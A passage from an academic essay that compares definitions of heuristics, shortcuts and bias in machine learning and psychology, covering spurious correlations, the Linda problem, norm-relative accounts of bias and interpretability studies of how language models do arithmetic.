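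The training method also matters. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, in images whose colour matched the correct group 90% of the time. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variation between images and the digit group for about 17%, and the networks learned colour first. When each training step used all the images, the network's gradients (the directions in which each image pushed its weights) still separated the images by colour at the end of training. When each step used a random batch of 128, the gradients separated them by digit group. The network trained on small batches was also slightly more accurate on new images from the same source (98.06% compared with 97.10%). Both networks learned from the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

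### When extra reliance lowers the test error

Too much reliance on a spurious feature can still improve a network's test score. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Their inputs have a core part *x* and a spurious part *b*, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. The label *g* depends only on the core part, but the two parts are correlated. They measure spurious reliance as

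*C* = Cov(*f*(*x̃*, *b*), *g*),

where *f* is the model's output and *x̃* is the core part of an unrelated example. In their illustration, this amounts to replacing the boat with a truck, keeping the blue background, and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. A model that ignores the background has a *C* of zero.

A small example shows how a penalty creates this reliance. Suppose the label equals a core number, and a background number has a correlation of 0.8 with the core number. Both numbers have variance 1. The best prediction gives the core number a weight of 1 and the background number a weight of 0. Adding a penalty of 0.6 times the sum of the squared weights changes the best weights to 0.5 and 0.25, because two small weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. *C* rises from 0 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With a very large penalty, both weights and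 *C* shrink towards zero.

In this small case the penalty only does harm, because there is no noise and the distribution is known. With a limited, noisy sample, a penalty can reduce total error by reducing variance. Bombari and Mondelli proved that in this setting the penalty with the lowest test error is above zero and lies in the range where increasing it also increases *C*. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs, core inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and enough training examples relative to the number of inputs.

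This result shows that "what the evidence warrants" is ambiguous. Someone who knew the whole distribution would give the background no weight, so by Hermann and colleagues' standard all of the tuned model's reliance on it is excess. But the engineer who tuned the model had only a sample, and no ridge model trained on that sample with a different penalty would have a lower expected test error. Some of the reliance that is excess under the formula can therefore be a sensible response to limited data, much as Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that heuristics can be.

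The extra reliance becomes harmful when the background no longer goes with the object. If outputs and labels both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error on such cases is at least

2 − 2√(1 − *C*²).

When *C* is 0.6, this is 0.4, although the model's error on ordinary cases might be much smaller. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a very wide network with a fixed random hidden layer behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when nobody adds one. This may explain why they found spurious reliance in ordinary two-layer networks trained with almost no penalty.

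### Comparing errors on pairs

Li and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't require an optimal classifier. It compares a model's errors on pairs of inputs where two features conflict. For features *A* and *B*, let

*S*(*A*) = E[δ(*f*) − δ(*Y*)],

averaged over pairs that differ in *A* but have the same value of *B*. Here δ(*f*) is 1 if the model gives both inputs the same answer and 0 if it doesn't, and δ(*Y*) is 1 if both have the same correct label and 0 if they don't. *S*(*B*) is the same average over pairs that differ in *B* but not in *A*. *A* is a shortcut relative to *B* if *S*(*A*) is less than *S*(*B*), and the shortcut bias is (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*A*))/2.

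For example, if a network classifies a cow on grass and a cow on sand as different animals, that result contributes −1 to the average for the background. If a network classifies a cow and a camel as the same animal because both are on grass, that result contributes +1 to the average for the species.

Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that has the same value for two inputs exactly when their labels are the same. Shape is wrong in 10% of photographs, so the only core feature is the species itself. They prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to another feature. They also prove that any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut feature relative to the core feature, and conclude that models almost inevitably risk shortcut learning.

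The second proof is much less informative than this conclusion suggests, because the shortcut feature it constructs is the model's own output. The paper's definition allows this, since a feature only has to take as many different values as there are classes. For any network that makes some mistakes and doesn't always give the same answer, the difference δ(*f*) − δ(*Y*) is −1 whenever two photographs get different answers but show the same species. It is +1 whenever they get the same answer but show different species. (The published proof has 0 here, but the definition gives 1.) The network's shortcut bias is therefore 1, the maximum.

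This applies equally to the background rule, the shape rule and the Bayes-optimal classifier. The definition makes every fallible heuristic that can give both answers a shortcut to the greatest possible degree, so it can't separate heuristics from shortcuts. Chow made a similar objection to defining a heuristic as any procedure that doesn't guarantee the right answer.

A network that always answers "cow" needs a separate argument, because its output has only one value and so isn't a feature. The theorem still holds. *S* is 0 for the background and 1 for the species, so the background is a shortcut with a bias of 0.5, even though the network doesn't use the background.

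Li and colleagues say that a shortcut should be easy to learn, which might exclude a model's own output, but their formula doesn't measure ease of learning. Another way to exclude the output is to allow only features that someone named before looking at the model's answers. The table applies the definition to background and shape and gives the shortcut bias of whichever cue the network follows relative to the cue it ignores.

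| Cue the network follows | Ordinary | Ordinary, in the variant | Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Whichever cue the network follows is a shortcut relative to the other, even when following it is the best possible policy. The size of the bias is more useful, because it is smaller for the more accurate rule in both sets of ordinary photographs. But in the zoo the two rules have the same bias, even though one is right 10% of the time and the other 90%. Comparing pairs only shows whether a network groups the photographs correctly, so a network that swapped the names of the two animals would get the same score.

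### An optimum for one distribution

Hermann and colleagues' measure distinguishes these two rules in the zoo, but only if someone calculates the optimum for the zoo. The background is right 10% of the time there, so its log-odds are −2.20 and grass is evidence for a camel. The optimal classifier follows shape whenever the cues conflict, and the network's excess is 2. The same network's excess was zero in the meadow, so an engineer who measured excess only on the training distribution would not detect that the network fails on 90% of zoo photographs.

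A network that follows shape, by contrast, uses the background less than the evidence warrants. In the meadow its reliance is −1 and the optimal classifier's is +1, so its shortcut bias is −2. The network is therefore less accurate on ordinary photographs, but an engineer who expected zoo photographs would want it. A shortcut bias of zero is thus the wrong target for someone preparing for a distribution shift.

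As with ecological rationality, one therefore has to choose an environment first. As the share of zoo photographs grows, the optimal classifier stops following the background when the share reaches 1/17, the same threshold as before. The excess jumps from 0 to 2 at that point, even though the background and shape rules are equally accurate there. The jump occurs because each cue has only two values. With Hermann and colleagues' continuous features, the optimal weights change gradually, and so does the excess.

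A defender of the measure can reply that it was meant to explain a network's reliance, not to predict where the network will fail. Reliance that the optimal classifier shares comes from the data, while the excess comes from the network, its training or the limited size of its sample. An engineer can use this distinction to decide what to change. In the original example, Fabi and Hagendorff are right to blame the dataset, and the engineer should collect more photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. In the variant, the ordinary photographs already favour shape, so the engineer should look for whatever prevented the network from using it.

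## The view that no definition works without a chosen norm

The background rule has no shortcut bias in the meadow by Hermann and colleagues' measure, but it is a shortcut there by Veitch and colleagues' definition, because its answer changes whenever someone repaints the background. Both calculations are right, but the two groups judge the rule by different norms, that is, different standards for what counts as correct. Some philosophers conclude that something can be biased only relative to a norm.

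### Bias as a systematic departure

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a norm-theoretic account of bias, which defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias* that these norms can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). In her example, Mary applies to study mathematics. An evaluator who disregards her exceptional grades departs from the norm of following the evidence, and one who won't consider her because he doesn't respect women departs from a moral norm. An evaluator who accidentally misread one of her grades would have made a mistake but shown no bias, because the departure has to be systematic.

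Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Calling an evaluator biased is a criticism, while calling a coin biased only means that it departs from the standard set by a fair coin. The non-pejorative sense helps Kelly's account cover technical uses. Statistical bias fits easily because its formula contains the standard, the true value *r*(*x*). Inductive bias is harder to fit, because a learner that draws a straight line through five points has an inductive bias towards straight lines, but it isn't obvious what standard it has departed from.

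According to Johnson, Kelly answers that good and bad biases both violate a supposed norm of symmetry, which says to treat like cases alike. Kelly doesn't think this norm always holds. A donkey standing between two identical bales of hay would starve if it refused to favour one. Similarly, a learner has to favour one rule when several fit its data equally well.

In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly relies on that sense to defend his account against counterexamples and to answer sceptics who say we cannot know that the external world exists. He concedes that we are biased against the sceptics' hypotheses but maintains that we know them to be false. Berker argues that the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative bias fails in both places. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are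 and denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

Engineers can keep the term "inductive bias" however this argument is resolved, because they have defined it explicitly. But Berker's suspicion is a useful warning. A researcher who shows that a network relies more on backgrounds than on shapes has found an inductive bias, and needs a further argument to show that the bias is a flaw.

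Johnson defends a rival, functional account that leaves norms out of the definition. She defines a bias as whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and uses this to decide whether a shaded circle bulges outwards or inwards. The assumption is usually right, so it is hard to see it as a departure from a norm. Kelly replies that in many paradigmatic cases of bias, the evidence does not leave the conclusion open. Mary's grades, for instance, may have been all the evidence her evaluator needed. Johnson accepts that her account needs an additional theory to separate good biases from bad ones. That theory would have to include norms, so her account only postpones the choice of norm.

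If Kelly is right, "biased" describes a relation between a pattern of judgements and a norm, and the same pattern can violate one norm while satisfying another. *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept* (Seppälä, 2022) discusses such a case. The psychologist Joseph Cesario had criticised experiments on discrimination, arguing that participants who act on stereotypes might not be making an error from a Bayesian perspective. Seppälä answers that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call the decisions biased and erroneous, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. Both could be right about the same decision, since they judge it by different norms.

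### The Linda problem

The best-known dispute over norms concerns a fictional woman called Linda. She is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked people which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people choose the feminist bank teller. This violates the conjunction rule of probability,

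P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*),

because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that such answers are not fallacies, since statisticians disagree about whether single events have probabilities. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in the long run. There is only one Linda, so for a frequentist the question is meaningless and no answer to it can violate probability theory.

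Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call this position "normative agnosticism" and consider it far too permissive. It would imply that someone who gave a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite had made no mistake. Their best argument is that the conjunction rule rests on logic and requires no numerical probabilities. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, she must be a bank teller, but not the other way round. Most subjects also preferred to bet on "feminist bank teller". That choice can be called a mistake without deciding what probability means, because a bet on "bank teller" would win in every case where theirs won and in some where theirs lost.

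Gigerenzer (1996) has a better reply than the one about frequentists. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, he argues that researchers can't tell whether an answer is wrong until they know how people understood the question. In the studies he cites, between 20% and 50% of subjects seem to have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement. If 50 of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 40 of these are feminists, subjects who read it this way are comparing 40 women with 10, and the feminist bank teller is the right choice. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English. Gigerenzer calls a norm content-blind if researchers apply it without considering how people might understand the question, and he points out that someone applying the conjunction rule this way wouldn't need to read Linda's description.

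Kahneman and Tversky tested their interpretation by asking separate groups about each possibility. They told Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and their median answer was in the range 13–20. Another group estimated how many were bank tellers and active feminists, and their median answer was "more than 50". Neither group saw both options, so the contrast could not have led anyone to read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". In a third group, which saw both options, 64% gave estimates that obeyed the rule.

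Gigerenzer objects that nobody in the separate groups was inconsistent, because no individual answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. Gigerenzer is right that no individual violated the conjunction rule, but both groups considered the same 1,000 women, and the number of bank tellers among them can't be smaller than the number of feminist bank tellers. At least one of the median estimates must therefore be wrong, so the experiment provides evidence of inaccuracy, whether or not it also shows incoherence.

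### Single cases and frequencies

The Stanford students estimated frequencies, so their errors show that replacing probabilities with frequencies doesn't always solve the problem. The change often helps when people see both options. Gigerenzer reports that violations in the Linda problem fall from about 85% to 20% or less when researchers ask how many women fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar effect when they asked how many men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and how many had had one and were also over 55. Of the subjects who estimated percentages, 65% violated the rule, compared with 25% of those who estimated numbers of men. Kahneman and Tversky think counting people makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other. Gigerenzer replies that this only redescribes the result, and he wants a model of the mental process that predicts when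 people will notice.

Confidence judgements show more clearly how the choice between single cases and frequencies can reverse a verdict. Kahneman and Tversky describe a study in which students answered 72% of questions about psychology correctly. The students' confidence in each answer averaged 81%, but their estimates of how many they had got right overall averaged only 63%. They were therefore overconfident by 9 percentage points about single answers and underconfident by 9 points about the total. Kahneman and Tversky say that they disagree with Gigerenzer here about norms, not facts. They think that confidence in single answers should match accuracy, while Gigerenzer questions whether a long-run frequency can show that a degree of belief in a single event is wrong.

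Gigerenzer told Vranas that he had never meant to deny that norms for single cases exist (Vranas, 2000, *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*). He objected that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed such norms without defending them. Vranas therefore defends the rule that degrees of confidence should obey the probability calculus.

One of his arguments, known as a Dutch book, involves bets. Suppose someone is 10% confident that Linda is a bank teller and 30% confident that she is a feminist bank teller. This person should regard 10 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller, and 30 cents for one that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker can then buy the first bet from them for 10 cents and sell them the second for 30. This leaves the person 20 cents down, and they can't win it back, because whenever they collect $1 on the second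 bet they owe $1 on the first.

Vranas also cites Joyce's 1998 proof that, for any degrees of confidence that violate the probability calculus, there are others that obey it and are more accurate whatever turns out to be true. The table illustrates this with squared errors, summed over the two statements about Linda.

| What is true of Linda | Error with 10% for "bank teller" and 30% for "feminist bank teller" | Error with 20% for both |
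|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Bank teller but not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Under the theorem, a coherent person can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. Someone who was 90% confident in both statements would be coherent, but if Linda were not a bank teller, their error would be 1.62, about 16 times that of the incoherent person. An advocate of ecological rationality could reasonably prefer the incoherent person's estimates, but anyone who knew about the incoherence could improve those estimates without learning more about Linda.

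In correspondence with Vranas, Gigerenzer answered that a norm must be justified for each particular problem. Vranas replied that betting arguments by their nature apply to every problem. Gigerenzer (2001) repeats that one has to analyse the situation before constructing a norm, including which group of cases people have in mind, because a question about a single event doesn't specify this group. The two positions are easier to combine than this exchange suggests, because Vranas gives good reasons for people's beliefs to obey the conjunction rule, but his arguments can't show which beliefs people were expressing when they chose the feminist bank teller.

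### Four norms for spurious correlations

Machine-learning researchers also apply several norms to the same failures, usually without arguing about it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveys how these researchers explain what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang searched a database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 free-to-read papers with at least one citation. From a random 200 of these they kept the 49 that were relevant, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 papers and developed a set of categories, which they then applied to the remaining 513 papers. They kept 222 of those, for a total of 287.

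They found four "pragmatic frames", or practical reasons for objecting to a correlation. A paper could use more than one.

| Frame | A model should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

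Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation, although in statistics a spurious correlation is by definition non-causal. The percentages describe how researchers justify their work, not what their methods calculate. Bell and Wang also chose the four categories before they read most of the papers, though they watched for explanations that didn't fit.

They illustrate the frames with a chest X-ray network that relied on a metal token, as in Fabi and Hagendorff's example. John Zech and colleagues had trained it to detect pneumonia, using scans from three hospitals. The token's position varied between hospitals, so it indicated where a scan came from and therefore how common the disease was there. The network fails by all four norms, but for different reasons:

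- **Relevance:** The token is not part of the patient's lungs. The network would fail this norm even if every diagnosis were correct.
- **Generalisability:** Another hospital may place its tokens differently or have a different rate of pneumonia. If all hospitals followed the same pattern as these three, the network would pass.
- **Human-likeness:** A doctor would look for signs of disease in the lungs. But a network that discovered a real sign of pneumonia unknown to doctors would fail this norm too.
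- **Harmfulness:** A wrong diagnosis could injure a patient. The same network would do no such harm if nobody used it for treatment.

Other systems can meet one norm and violate another. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Minority groups are often the targets of online abuse, so mentions of these groups predict abuse, and this correlation is stable enough to meet the norm of generalisability. But software that relies on it will also remove innocent posts by and about members of these groups, which violates the norm of harmfulness.

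Each norm also leaves something for researchers to specify. Those who appeal to generalisability rarely say which new data they mean, and no correlation holds in all possible data. Human-likeness is hard to define because some findings about visual perception differ between societies. Relevance depends on the labels available. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person posing with a fish they have caught. The picture is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and ImageNet has no label for "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user expects and is rarely a property of the data. Eisenstein likewise argues that nobody can define spuriousness without domain knowledge.

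### A relation with four parts

If a verdict depends on a norm, one can still formalise it by including the norm in the definition. Let *f* be a rule, *D* a distribution of cases and *N* a norm. For each case *x*, let *d*(*f*, *x*) measure how far the rule departs from the norm. The average departure is

Δ(*f*, *D*, *N*) = E[*d*(*f*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*,

and the rule is at fault relative to *D* and *N* if Δ is greater than a tolerance ε.

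The tolerance matters because hardly any rule satisfies a norm perfectly. Kahneman and Tversky point out that when Gigerenzer's subjects drew the descriptions of engineers and lawyers themselves, their answers to all six informative descriptions still departed from Bayes' rule by 6.6% to 15.5%, in the direction that representativeness predicts. These answers would count as biased under a tolerance of 5% but not under one of 20%.

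In the cow-and-camel example, one possible norm is accuracy, where *d* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Another is invariance, where *d* is 1 if repainting the background would change the answer and 0 if it wouldn't. The table gives Δ for the background rule and the shape rule.

| Rule and norm | Ordinary | Ordinary, in the variant | Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule, accuracy | 5% | 15% | 90% |
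| Shape rule, accuracy | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Background rule, invariance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape rule, invariance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the tolerance is 7%, then on ordinary photographs the background rule is acceptable by the norm of accuracy and the shape rule is at fault. The norm of invariance reverses these judgements. Raising the tolerance to 12% makes both rules acceptable by the norm of accuracy, but the background rule remains at fault by the norm of invariance at any tolerance below 100%.

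A definition that depends on a chosen norm can still be formalised, because anyone who accepts the same four inputs will calculate the same verdict. Speed is also relative, and physicists can still calculate it. A passenger sitting in a train has a speed of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 km/h relative to the track. The comparison is imperfect because nobody argues about which speed is the true one, whereas Kahneman, Tversky and Gigerenzer did argue about which norm people ought to follow.

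The formula can't settle that argument, because any norm can be inserted into it. If the norm were that every animal photographed on a Tuesday is a camel, every sensible rule would be at fault. Kelly excludes such cases by requiring that a norm be genuine, but which norms are genuine is a question for ethics and the theory of knowledge, and can't be measured on a network. Some norms are also much harder to write down than others. One can include harm by making *d* larger for a missed case of pneumonia than for a false alarm, and people can then debate the numbers. But one would first need an agreed account of how people recognise things before including human-likeness.

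Even with all four inputs fixed, Δ measures only how much a rule departs from the norm, and Kelly's definition of bias also requires the departure to be systematic. On ordinary photographs, the background rule misclassifies every cow on sand and no cow on grass, so its errors are systematic when the photographs are grouped by background. When they are grouped by the animal's apparent shape, the rule misclassifies 5% of the cows that look like cows and 5% of those that look like camels, so its errors seem random. The shape rule's errors are systematic when the photographs are grouped by shape and seem random when they are grouped by background. Anyone applying the definition therefore also has to choose how to group the cases. They can write the grouping into the norm, for example by requiring equal error rates on grass and on sand, but the formula doesn't determine that choice either.

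The four inputs also do not determine how a network arrives at its answers. The background-follower has the same Δ as the network that weighs both cues for ordinary photographs, under both norms in the table and for every distribution, even though only the background-follower ignores part of the available information.

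## Whether the difference can be seen inside a network

The background-follower and the network that weighs both cues can give the same answers but compute them differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace how trained networks compute their answers, which would reveal this difference. If heuristics and shortcuts differ in mechanism, these methods should be able to separate them. If they differ only in how well a rule fits a distribution or a norm, inspecting the network can't separate them, because moving the camera from the meadow to the zoo changes how well the rule fits but nothing inside the network.

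### Three rules in BERT

Early studies inferred a network's rule from its mistakes. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined four models trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs built for the same task as SNLI. They suspected that the models used three simple rules to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first.

| The second sentence follows if | Example where the rule is wrong | Training pairs for and against |
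|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first (lexical overlap) | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 and 261 |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the first (subsequence) | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

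On the training pairs they apply to, the rules are right about 89%, 95% and 95% of the time, close to the accuracy of the background rule in the meadow. McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new pairs, called HANS, half of which contradict the rules. When a rule gave the wrong answer, the models were usually right less than 10% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so this is good evidence that the models used something like these rules. McCoy and colleagues called the rules heuristics, but they also meet the working definition of shortcuts.

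The strongest of the four models was BERT, a now outdated language model. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object had swapped places, but got 39% right when the first sentence joined two people with "and", so it didn't always follow the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues also cite evidence that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tests, but its answers alone couldn't show what it did with that information.

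Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, removed parts of BERT, mainly attention heads, which move information between words. They replaced the output of each removed part with its average. With half the parts removed, different versions of the network stayed within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one type of HANS pair ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, the networks almost always followed the simple rules and still scored 74–76% on MNLI.

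Nine attention heads remained in every version, and four of them mainly linked words that appear in both sentences. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed all nine from the full model, it did much worse on the difficult pairs, because BERT had learned to handle those pairs by adding heads that used the output of the first nine. The same component can therefore be part of a shortcut or of a better rule, depending on how the rest of the network uses its output.

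### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic allows a sharper test because the right answers are undisputed and exact methods exist. In this debate, an algorithm is a single procedure that works for every input of a given kind, such as column addition. A heuristic covers only some inputs or gives only part of the answer. The contrast isn't absolute, since the heuristic take-the-best is also an explicit procedure, but it gives researchers something to look for inside a network.

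Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, including Llama3-8B, on questions such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the model on this question but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". If *r* is the right answer to the first question and *r*′ the right answer to the second, the effect of the replacement is

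½ [(*P*\*(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) ÷ *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P*\*(*r*)) ÷ *P*\*(*r*)],

where *P* and *P*\* are the model's probabilities before and after it. The effect is large when the replacement makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely.

They then checked whether the components they had found were enough, by replacing the activity of all the others with its average. They measured

faithfulness = (*NL*(circuit) − *NL*(nothing)) ÷ (*NL*(model) − *NL*(nothing)),

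where *NL* is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. "Nothing" means that every component has its average activity. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. This doesn't mean that it answered 96% of the questions correctly, because the right answer can score just below the winning one.

Within this circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded to recognisable patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues defined several such patterns and assigned a neuron to one if the questions that most activated it overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. With an overlap threshold of 60%, they classified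 91% of the neurons.

Several patterns together can determine the answer, though none does so alone. Suppose one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports even answers, and a third supports answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three, and further neurons can narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues called this combination a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor simply memorise answers.

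They tested the idea by removing neurons. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other questions. They also chose which neurons to remove separately for each question, according to which patterns it fit. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

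Nikankin and colleagues found that questions Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than questions it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A shortage of matching heuristics therefore doesn't explain the mistakes, and their number doesn't predict whether the network will answer correctly.

The patterns also don't depend on the wording of the question. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a group of neurons in three Llama models that contributed to the same calculation in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model failed in one format, they replaced these neurons' activity with activity copied from a format where it had succeeded. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity probably already contained the answer,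 since a simple classifier can read the answer from the layers they used. The result is therefore better evidence that the formats share a final stage than that they share the whole calculation.

### More orderly accounts of addition

Other researchers have found more organisation in the same kind of model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had used, and a close relative of a third, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately by

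[*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle where positions repeat every *T* numbers. On the circle for *T* = 10, for example, 7 and 17 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The models could add numbers by adding angles. To add 7 and 6, seven tenths of a turn plus six tenths makes one full turn and three tenths, which gives 3, the last digit of 13. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

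In GPT-J, one of the three models, this nine-part description of the sum sometimes captured the network's internal state better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how the network computes the sum is less complete. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several.

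*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying the step itself, tracing addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%, although every other layer was still intact. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes where the sum falls on a circle of a particular size. The model uses the same neurons to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

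An orderly procedure can still make systematic errors. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the language model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from left to right, so it has to know what to carry before it has written the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …,

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

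On their account, the model's estimate of Φ is noisy. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, a true value of 0.98 would appear to exceed 1 about 34% of the time, while a true value of 0.5 almost never would. Errors should therefore occur mostly when Φ is close to a whole number, and the digit should be off by one. Wen and colleagues observed this pattern.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes failures on similar problems to a heuristic that looks only one column ahead to decide what to carry. With random digits, that column leaves the carry uncertain in 10% of cases for sums of two numbers and 20% for sums of three. These are also cases where Φ is close to a whole number. A heuristic that ignores most columns and a noisy version of an exact calculation can therefore fail in much the same places, so where the errors occur doesn't show which one a network uses.

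### Whether the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Two of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found deal with whether a sum is odd or even. When they removed these two, the model became more likely to choose a neighbouring number of the wrong parity. In Nikankin and colleagues' classification, a neuron like this would be a heuristic, because it detects one simple pattern and supports half of all possible answers. In Feucht and colleagues' account, it is part of a general method of addition. Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron, because a general method can have parts that each detect one simple pattern.

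*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar point about networks trained on addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock. Its proposed algorithm splits the problem into smaller ones, each of which leaves a set of possible answers, and picks the answer common to all the sets. Networks can carry out this algorithm with quite different circuits, just as one program can be compiled into different machine code. A bag of rules about remainders could therefore be an algorithm, provided that together the rules leave exactly one answer to every possible question. For example, a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 always determine its last digit.

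Researchers still disagree about how much of the network's arithmetic has this structure. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism, which also includes rules about ranges and particular digits. Across the four operations they studied, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The evidence for an orderly procedure comes mostly from addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description worked less well than a general statistical summary on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5. The accounts therefore seem largely compatible for adding small numbers, but a looser collection of rules may still describe multiplication and division better.

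The answer may also depend on how a network stores numbers. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models store a number such as 226 as a single token, while column addition needs separate digits. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues nevertheless found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, both in models that store numbers whole and in models that split them into digits. Training also matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication developed an explicit representation of the carry when its training format put a space before each digit of the answer. It attributes the heuristics in large language models to training data that never forced them to learn systematic carrying.

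However, finding periodic patterns in a network isn't enough to show that it has an algorithm. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), such patterns are universal in language models, but the arrangement that lets a simple classifier separate numbers by their remainders appears only with certain data, network designs and training methods. Experiments that alter the patterns and check how the answers change, like those of Feucht and colleagues, are therefore much stronger evidence of an algorithm.

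### Shortcuts that skip steps

Computer scientists use "shortcut" in a third sense, for a computation that reaches the result in fewer steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), the steps belong to an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its next state depends only on its present state and the next input:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ).

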